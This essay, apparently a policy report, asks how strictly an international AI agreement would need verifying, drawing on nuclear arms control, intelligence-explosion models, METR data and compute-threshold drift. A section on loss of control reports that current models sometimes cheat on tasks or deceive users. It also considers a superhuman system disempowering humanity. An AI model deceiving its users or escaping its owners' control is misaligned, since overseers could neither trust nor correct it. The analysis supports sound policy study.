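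The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from weapons grade. That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that they have not been able to do so since the bombing, and that Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while the United States threatens further attacks. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the IAEA can no longer establish how much of the uranium there is or where it is.

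The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). They probably made it harder for Iran to enrich more uranium, but they also ended the inspections that had shown where its existing stock was, and that stock is the material that matters most.

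### Hidden warheads in a world without any

Abolishing nuclear weapons would be harder to verify than stopping a first bomb or limiting large arsenals. States that once had thousands of warheads would have to show that they had kept none. Suppose such a state had produced 100 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium and could account for all but 1 percent. The missing tonne might be waste and measurement error, or the state might have hidden enough uranium for forty bombs. If no other state had nuclear weapons, those bombs would give it a monopoly. The IAEA helped to verify that South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons, but South Africa had built only six.

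In 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal, published *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. The advisers thought that inspection alone could not police rival national nuclear industries. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. A state caught operating such a plant would be in violation whatever purpose it claimed. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no state could get far ahead of the others by seizing the plants on its territory. The United States proposed a version of this plan to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

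Schelling wrote about abolition again in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009). He expected that after abolition, a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild nuclear weapons at short notice and to strike each other's nuclear facilities preemptively. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote, and whoever got the first few weapons could coerce the others or attack first.

Jonathan Schell had been more hopeful in *The Abolition* (1984), arguing that the ability to rebuild would deter cheating because a state that revealed hidden bombs would soon face rivals who had bombs again. This could make a small violation tolerable even when arsenals were supposed to be at zero. But the rivals' factories would have to survive long enough to build those bombs. If the cheat could destroy the factories with its hidden bombs, the ability to rebuild would be no better a deterrent than Wohlstetter's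 ten vulnerable bombers. Spreading out or protecting the factories might therefore do as much for security as finding the last few warheads.

Nuclear verification standards have always differed between agreements. The IAEA has applied a stricter standard than the superpower treaties did, and verifying the abolition of nuclear weapons would require an even stricter one. An AI standard higher than New START's would therefore have precedents, although they come from agreements with a different structure.

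### How well does the comparison fit the United States and China?

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only facilities that they choose. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's 2024 findings for these five covered "selected facilities", from which they may withdraw material. The United States and China are among the five, so neither has accepted the full safeguards that writers on AI sometimes propose to copy. Both already have advanced AI, and an agreement like Daley's would regulate something they would go on doing, so in that respect it would resemble arms limitation.

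Enforcement differs even more. Nonproliferation has relied on strong states putting pressure on weaker ones, and it has worked poorly when the violator had protection. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, notes that states have tended not to invoke formal challenge inspections against a violator with a great-power patron. For AI, it proposes letting unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would help start an inspection, but it would not force a great power to admit inspectors. The United States and China can each veto Security Council action, and neither could bomb the other's data centers without risking nuclear war.

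Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that an IAEA for AI would not settle how to respond to a state that refuses to follow the rules. The injured party's main options would be trade restrictions, countermeasures and restarting its own AI work. If these could not undo the violator's gain, near-certain detection would be worth much less than it is against a weak state.

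An independent inspectorate might still be useful. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the IAEA took samples in North Korea at facilities that American officials almost certainly could not have visited. China might likewise admit neutral inspectors to sites where it would refuse Americans, and the United States might admit them where it would refuse Chinese inspectors.

The closest resemblance is that inspectors could in principle count the chips used for large training runs, as the IAEA counts nuclear material. But chips do not give off radiation or leave particles that reveal years later what they were used for. Destroying the chips also would not remove a finished model, which is a file its owner can copy. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, which is why the IAEA has been able to keep its "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kg for more than forty years.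 An equivalent threshold for AI would need regular revision because training methods keep improving.

An AI agreement could more easily borrow the IAEA's method than its numbers. The IAEA estimates how long a violator would need to turn diverted nuclear material into a weapon, and sets its deadline for detection accordingly. Experts could put that time at seven to ten days for plutonium metal because they knew the steps involved. Nobody has yet established how long a violator would need to benefit from a hidden training run, or whether the result would be a decisive advantage.

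## What would make a single hidden training run decisive?

The steps between a hidden training run and a decisive advantage are partly guesswork. In the strongest version of the argument, the run produces a model that can do AI research. The cheating party runs many copies of it, which develop better AI that speeds up the next round of research. Within months, the cheating party has systems far beyond its rivals' and uses them to gain military or political power before anyone can respond.

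All five steps have to work. If each has an 80 percent chance of working once the earlier ones have, the whole chain has about a one-in-three chance. That makes a decisive outcome unlikely, but few governments would accept a one-in-three chance of ending up at a rival's mercy.

### Who expects a decisive advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. He thought a single project might gain one if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, because the leader would probably complete that transition before a second project began it. If the transition took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time.

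Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is more confident. He wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In an essay that year, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". This is a weaker claim, because a country with a superior army can still face a nuclear-armed opponent.

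Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the argument without endorsing it. They find two conditions that would have to hold for the United States to be right to race for superintelligence, by which they mean AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. First, the leap in military capability would have to be extremely fast or discontinuous, because other states could match a gradual improvement, or see where it was heading and interfere. Second, the new AI would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's threat to retaliate.

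Less extreme AI would probably meet neither condition. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would benefit from it mainly by spreading it through its economy, which other states could also do. A secret run that only reproduced a rival's best model would therefore not be decisive. A decisive run would have to start a process that rivals couldn't match in time, and that depends largely on whether AI can improve AI.

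### From one model to a research workforce

A training run produces a file of model weights. The owner can turn that file into a research workforce only if the model is good enough to do AI research with little human help and the owner has enough chips to run many copies of it.

The chips that trained the model can also run it. Suppose a run takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 100 days, and the finished model needs 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations for each token, or word fragment, it reads or writes. The same chips could then produce about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens a day. If each copy of the model writes ten million tokens a day, that is enough for 50,000 copies running continuously. These figures are illustrative, and real systems would run fewer copies because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training.

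Eth and Davidson (2025) similarly argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can carry out all of AI development, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

Fifty thousand copies of one model are worth less than fifty thousand different scientists, because the copies share blind spots and often duplicate each other's work. Running them also uses chips needed for the experiments they propose and for training their successors. An open project can buy more chips, but a covert one risks exposure each time it buys more.

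### The software feedback loop

A party that cheats with a fixed stock of chips can still make progress by improving its software, such as its training methods or model designs. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, which helps them improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work.

A standard model of research captures both forces. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies a version of it to technology in general:

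growth rate of *A* = *α* × *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

For AI, *A* is software quality, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do with the software. *R* is research effort and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is below one when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly further improvements get harder.

If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling *A* doubles the research the chips can do, so *R* doubles too. Replacing *R* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>. Progress then speeds up if *λ* is greater than *β* and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/*β* is the number of doublings in software quality that each doubling of research effort brings.

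Modest differences in *r* have large effects. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes two months and the researchers never duplicate work (*λ* = 1). Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would then take:

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | About 170 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 19 percent longer | About 4 years |
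| 1.0 | Takes the same time | 20 months |
| 1.2 | Takes 11 percent less time | About 13 months |
| 2.0 | Takes 29 percent less time | About 7 months |

The figures for *r* above one could not hold for ever, because the calculation ignores any limit on how good software can get. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the accelerating case "foom" and the slowing case "fizzle", terms it takes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

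To find out which is more likely, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which implies that *r* is above one. They conclude that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without more computing power. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), similarly allows for such progress taking months or a couple of years.

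The estimates of *r* are shaky. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that existing estimates measure how efficiently software uses compute in training, although the loop also depends on how much compute the finished model needs to run. A more serious problem is that the numbers of chips and researchers grew at the same time in the past, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the chips. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A covert project cannot count on discovering or using such improvements if it cannot expand its compute.

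Automating AI research could help a state that cheated even if progress did not keep accelerating. Davidson puts the speedup in that case at two to three times. A state that worked three times as fast for six months would do eighteen months' work. If its rival stayed at the old pace, the state would gain a year's lead, which might be valuable but not decisive.

### How much has AI already sped up AI research?

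Better evidence on the early steps came in November 2026 from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

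The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every case, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

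The models did worse when a task called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but this is much harder for choosing a research direction, where success may take a long time to confirm.

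This weakness could hold back the whole loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, so the ones AI cannot do limit the value of the rest. More efficient software lets the owner run more copies of an AI, but only more capable software shrinks the share of tasks that need people. A cheat whose AI could not choose research directions would have to recruit people who could, and any of them might reveal the project.

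METR staff also spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal performance data, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

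Outsiders cannot fully check these findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with data on unreleased models. A foreign government that judged a rival by its products might therefore miss the early stages of a feedback loop, even in a company that was hiding nothing unlawful.

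Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from growth in training compute as well as from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Software research in turn needs both labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips grows as before, research labour has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

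If Cotra is right, AI has already increased researchers' effective labour roughly tenfold. But by the same calculation, that increase has only doubled progress, which shows that other inputs matter a great deal.

AI performs less impressively in everyday work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models managed in practice and 41 times as long as those Google's managed.

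The step from copies to faster research therefore looks sound, at least inside a company with very many chips. The evidence that the gains compound is weaker. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says METR's findings moved him strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards, which he still considers uncertain.

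### Experiments and training time

The main reason for doubt is that ideas need testing, which takes compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace research compute. In their baseline model, the two were strong substitutes, so a surge in AI labour could drive progress by itself. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, labour could hardly replace compute at all, and ten times as many researchers on the same chips would discover little more than before. The data were limited, and the result depends almost entirely on whether progress needs experiments at full scale.

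Researchers might get around the bottleneck by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, or by improving software so that each experiment needs less compute. Some advances may not need experiments at all. Davidson thinks Anthropic's doubling already rules out the strictest view, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute speeds up too. A bottleneck could still appear later, after researchers have done the experiments that need little compute.

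Training also takes time. If a cheat needed three generations of models and each took three months to train, training alone would take nine months, however fast its AI researchers worked. If a monitoring system had an independent 50 percent chance of detecting the project each month, it would miss the project only about once in 500 attempts. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training could make each run shorter than the last. Monitors would then have the least time to detect the last runs, when the project was most dangerous.

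These constraints bind a covert project more tightly than they bind Anthropic, because it must do everything with the chips it has hidden. Its lead also depends on what its rival does in the meantime. Under Daley's proposed agreement, which permits declared runs of any size, the honest state could run its own feedback loop, probably on far more chips. Under a ban on advanced training, the honest state would have stopped such training, so even a slow secret project would pull ahead. A stricter limit on AI can therefore make cheating more rewarding, and so require stricter verification.

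### Could superior AI cancel nuclear retaliation?

Even if the loop works and the cheat has superhuman AI, its rival still has nuclear weapons. To impose its will completely, the cheat has to find those weapons, keep the order to fire from reaching them, or intercept them in flight.

Aschenbrenner thinks it could do all of this. He expects better sensors to locate even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Lieber and Press offer some support, having argued years before the current AI boom that better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to find. But Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any state the confidence it would need for a disarming first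 strike, partly because the defender can adapt too.

Submarines are the hardest part. Software can extract faint signals from noisy data only if there are sensors in place to collect them. A detection also goes out of date quickly. A day later, a submarine moving at five knots could be anywhere within an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, so the attacker must find every submarine at almost the same time and track it until the weapons arrive. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all ten submarines in the earlier example, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one, assuming independent outcomes. A single method that exposed the whole fleet could meet that standard, if the attacker were willing to rely on it untested.

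An attack on command systems needs less hardware and could be carried out without building new factories. An AI that was very good at finding software flaws might disrupt the warning networks and communications that leaders rely on to order retaliation. But governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders for decades. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its commanders were dead. A state that feared AI attacks could give its submarine captains more authority to fire, though this would increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised war.

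Missile defence depends most on industry. If AI raised an interceptor's chance of success from 50 to 90 percent, the 100 interceptors that the ABM Treaty allowed each side would stop about 90 of the 400 warheads on state B's submarines, and about 310 would get through. State A would need three interceptors for each warhead, or 1,200 in all, to bring the expected number of warheads getting through below one, and more if B used decoys. That many interceptors take years to build and are hard to hide.

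The capabilities are more threatening in combination. If A destroyed nine of the ten submarines and B's land-based forces, 100 interceptors would face only 40 warheads. With the old interceptors, seven or eight warheads would probably get through. With the improved ones, the expected number is about 0.2, or roughly a one-in-five chance that any warhead arrives. So a cheat might not need perfection in any one field, but it would need several new systems to work the first time, all on the same day.

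The industrial objection applies to most of this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects very fast technological progress to cause equally fast industrial growth, but its model treats physical labour and equipment as separate inputs that thinking cannot fully replace, and it allows for lags of a few years between research and results. Believers in a decisive advantage can answer that the lag would be shorter because superhuman engineers would need fewer prototypes and AI could get more out of existing satellites, sonar and weapons. But a leader who skipped the tests would be risking the country on an AI's assurance that everything would work.

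China has far fewer nuclear warheads and missile submarines than the United States, so the same advance in submarine tracking or missile defence would come closer to disarming China. China may therefore reasonably want stricter verification against a hidden American project than the United States needs against a Chinese one.

An AI advance could cause trouble even if it didn't work. In a 2018 RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn concluded that rivals' beliefs about AI could matter as much as its real abilities. A government that thought its deterrent was about to fail might disperse its weapons, loosen control over them or attack first.

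The cheat might also do great harm without a first strike. It could sabotage a rival's industry by cyberattack or win away the rival's allies with better technology. Nuclear weapons are a poor deterrent to such acts, because a threat to start a nuclear war over lost markets is hard to believe. But the cheat has not gained a decisive advantage as long as the rival can retaliate against an attack that threatens its existence.

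### What if the cheat loses control?

A superhuman system might not do what its owner wants. Scher and colleagues note that developers can shape a model's behaviour through training but cannot write its goals directly or reliably predict how it will act in situations unlike its training. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks or deceive their users despite developers' efforts to prevent it. Scher and colleagues fear that a much more capable system could permanently disempower humanity, perhaps by causing its extinction. This risk, more than competition between states, is why they want to stop the development of superintelligence.

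Experts disagree about how likely such an outcome is. Katzke and Futerman take no position, but they show that anyone who expects a decisive advantage has reason to worry about it. An AI able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would be equally dangerous to the state that built it. The rapid progress that would keep rivals from catching up would also leave little time to develop and test ways of controlling the system. Secrecy probably adds to the risk, since outside experts cannot check a hidden project's work.

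Fear of losing control might deter some governments from cheating, but not all. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, so it goes ahead. If verification convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 percent, restraint would become the safer choice. In this example, verification has to bring the government's estimate of that chance below 10 percent, a standard well short of near-certainty.

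The MIRI draft is far stricter, because it is meant to prevent the disaster no matter who causes it. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far less than the most powerful models of 2024 used, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make even a small run dangerous.

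Such strictness makes sense only if the agreement also restrains the projects that states declare. Under Daley's proposal, a state could lose control of a superintelligence it had trained openly and lawfully, so catching every hidden run would remove only part of the risk.

The risk of losing control of an AI system also changes how soon inspectors must detect a violation. A state threatened by a rival's use of AI may still have months to respond while the rival builds weapons or tests its plans. But if the system itself is the danger, inspectors have to find the project before the system can act on its own, because exposing it later would not restore the violator's control.

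## Do AI advantages accumulate like warheads or change the kind of weapon?

In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons both sides already have, from qualitative races, in which they introduce new kinds. Building extra warheads is quantitative, while developing a secret way to find submarines is qualitative. People who would accept the same tolerances for AI as for nuclear arms expect a hidden training run to work like extra warheads, while those who want a stricter standard expect it to work like a new weapon.

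### Why Huntington preferred qualitative races

Huntington thought qualitative arms races were safer than quantitative ones, which complicates the case for stricter verification of AI agreements. In a purely quantitative race, the side with more resources and determination pulls ahead and usually stays there. Costs rise, governments stir up hostility to justify them, and the side that is about to lose may prefer to fight. In a qualitative race, Huntington wrote, superiority "is always lost" once a state has achieved it. A new weapon devalues the old ones, so both sides start again from nearly level positions.

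The French navy had been roughly two-thirds as strong as the British for about a century when France launched its first ironclad, a steam warship with iron armour, in November 1859, a year before Britain did. By May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction to Britain's seven. Britain then outbuilt France, and by 1866 it led by nineteen to thirteen, close to the old ratio. France had equalled or surpassed the world's strongest navy for about five years, but the two countries did not go to war, so the military value of its lead was never tested.

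In 1905 Britain decided to build the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, including its own. Britain had 63 of the older type to Germany's 26, but by 1908 it had authorised twelve of the new type to Germany's nine. Britain took the risk because other navies were about to build such ships.

Huntington gave two reasons for doubting that a breakthrough would be decisive. Scientists working separately on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. A new weapon also takes years to go from design to mass production, so the rival hears of it and starts its own programme before the inventor has enough to win a war. He treated the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a rare exception, carried over from the Second World War. Even then, the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

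The second reason is much weaker for AI. A cheater would still need years to build interceptors or drones, but it could almost immediately run thousands of copies of its new model on the chips that trained it and use them for research or cyberattacks.

Huntington's link between quantitative races and war is also open to doubt. The Federation of American Scientists, which reprinted his essay in 1987, suggested that the link arises because a government buys weapons it can get quickly when it expects war soon, and has time for long research when it expects peace. If so, the historical pattern is weak evidence about whether a qualitative lead is safe.

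### What counting rules leave out

Huntington observed that successful arms agreements generally limit numbers. A government can control how many ships it builds more easily than what its scientists discover, and negotiators can foresee how a narrow limit will affect the balance. But such a limit pushes the competition into whatever the agreement leaves out.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows both effects. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Battleships were easy to count, and Huntington thought it helped the agreement that many people already believed battleships were past their peak. The treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in building cruisers instead. Britain and the United States did not settle that contest until 1930. The treaty also capped the tonnage of aircraft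 carriers, but not the quality of their aircraft. A carrier of the same tonnage could do far more damage in 1941 than in 1922, so tonnage had become a poor measure of naval power even when it was counted accurately.

The 1972 SALT agreement on offensive missiles had a similar gap, because it limited launchers but not warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. By 1975 it had replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three, which raised its land-based total from 1,054 warheads to 2,154 without adding any launchers. The Soviet Union followed, and in 1987 the Federation of American Scientists complained that the innovation had made America's own land-based missiles vulnerable.

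SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never ratified, partly closed the gap. It counted a missile as carrying multiple warheads if any missile of its type had been tested with them. Negotiators could write this rule because a new missile needs flight tests, which the other side could track. Counting rules can therefore cover a qualitative change if it involves a step that others can see. A better training method may involve no such step, because researchers can test it on the chips they use for other work.

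### How fast a compute threshold loses its meaning

A compute threshold, like a launcher count, is an indirect measure of capability. It becomes less reliable as developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute.

It is uncertain how much less compute AI developers need each year to match earlier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a two- to sixfold improvement a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times, based on how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), direct comparisons of models ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about ten. The rate is hard to measure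 because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before they can be used to track a long trend.

Suppose an agreement sets its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations because, when it is signed, that is the smallest run that can produce some dangerous ability. The table shows how the compute needed for that ability would then fall.

| Improvement per year | Needed after one year | Needed after three years | Time until a tenth of the threshold is enough |
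|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 years |
| 10 times | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 year |
| 50 times | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 7 months |

After a year at the middle rate, a state could train the dangerous model with a tenth of the permitted compute. It would not have to declare the run, and the run would not break the agreement, so even inspectors who could detect every violation would have nothing to report.

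The parties could lower the threshold on a schedule, but they would have to guess the rate. If they divided it by three each year when they should have divided it by ten, it would be about eleven times too high after two years. If they lowered it too fast, they would burden ordinary developers. Even a fixed threshold catches more of these developers over time, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. The European Union's AI law uses a threshold from 2023 to identify models that may pose systemic risks. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. A threshold can therefore become too low to single out the most advanced models while still being too high to catch every dangerous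 one.

The decline may be slower for small runs. Earlier researchers estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations on small models and, drawing also on published results, could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. They attribute most of the remainder to two changes that help more as runs get larger: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but warns that it extrapolates from small experiments across five orders of magnitude.

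Better data can help small runs too. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with about 3 percent of its training compute. A state could lawfully declare a large model, then use it to train a small one that the state need not declare. The small model would mostly reproduce abilities the state already had, so distillation would help the state hide a capability but probably not gain a lead.

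How much the drift matters depends on what the parties fear. If they fear losing control of a model with certain abilities, the threshold eventually fails because the compute needed to train such a model falls below it. Daley's agreement addresses the fear of surprise, and there the drift matters less as long as both sides know the same methods. An undeclared run just under the threshold might match the largest declared runs at first. If declared runs then grew fivefold a year, a run just under the threshold would have a fifth of their compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two, and better methods would help both kinds of run.

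Under such an agreement, the more serious danger is a training method that only one side knows. If the method made training ten times as efficient, a declared run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would produce a model as capable as the other side would expect from 10<sup>27</sup>. The state would have taken the other side completely by surprise while reporting its compute truthfully, so stricter detection of undeclared runs would not help.

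### Capability without a large new run

A developer can also improve a model after its main training run. It can train the model further to reason through problems, then let it work longer on each one, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model. On some benchmarks, training models to reason improved performance as much as the transformer had.

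*Beyond Training* (2026) calls this use of inference the dominant way of producing capability at the frontier. It adds that better algorithms would make an inference threshold outdated, just as they would a training threshold, by reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

Inference also takes computing power, however. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a model is dangerous only with a great deal of inference, running it at that scale may be feasible only in large data centers, which an agreement would monitor anyway. A model that is dangerous in a single copy is a harder case. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips could run it.

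### A secret weapon that changed little

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good test of whether a hidden qualitative advance is decisive. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to build a large one around new biotechnology, as Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The Soviet Union then signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and violated it for nearly two decades.

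The Soviet violation was enormous. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked under civilian cover. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the standard history, puts the staff at 65,000. Western governments had some warning. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, though Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. But the West learned the programme's full scale only from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. The first defector described a programme ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected.

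This programme had no obvious effect on the balance of power. The Soviet government could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having. It already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and germs would not have stopped American submarines from retaliating. The Soviet Union collapsed with the programme still largely secret. The weapons might have mattered a great deal in a war, but a very large, technically advanced and well-hidden violation did not make the Soviet Union dominant.

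The violation still did harm. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an American deception campaign in the late 1960s falsely implied that the United States had a secret programme, which may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The convention gave neither side a way to check, so verification might have been worth having even though the weapons were not decisive.

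The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence against the idea that secrecy and novelty are decisive by themselves. It is a limited test for AI, because biological weapons gave the Soviet Union another way to kill people, while a decisive AI system would have to prevent the other side from retaliating. The programme is therefore much weaker evidence about whether a secret advance in submarine tracking or in attacks on command systems would be decisive.

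Some secret leads have mattered more. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read much of Germany's Enigma traffic, and the Allies used it to steer convoys away from submarines. Germany never realised how much the codebreakers could read. But the advantage was fragile. When the German navy changed its submarine cipher machine in February 1942, the codebreakers lost that traffic for about ten months. The United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, and Japan, which could not retaliate in kind, surrendered within days. Yet the American monopoly on the bomb did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948.

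Both leads proved useful in a war already under way, against an opponent who could not respond in time. A secret AI model that was good at breaking into networks would resemble codebreaking more than germ weapons, since its owner could benefit from it without revealing it. But codebreaking did not replace large armies and navies, which still needed several years to win with its help.

### The part of an AI advantage that depends on chips

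Even a qualitative breakthrough in AI needs numbers behind it. A better model can do things that no quantity of the old one could, but its owner can run only as many copies as its chips allow. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes it possible to compare the two effects in AI research. In its model, a project with *L* human researchers, whose AI can do a share *α* of the research tasks, faces two ceilings:

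- With unlimited chips, it can do the work of at most *L* / (1 − *α*)<sup>2.56</sup> researchers, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.
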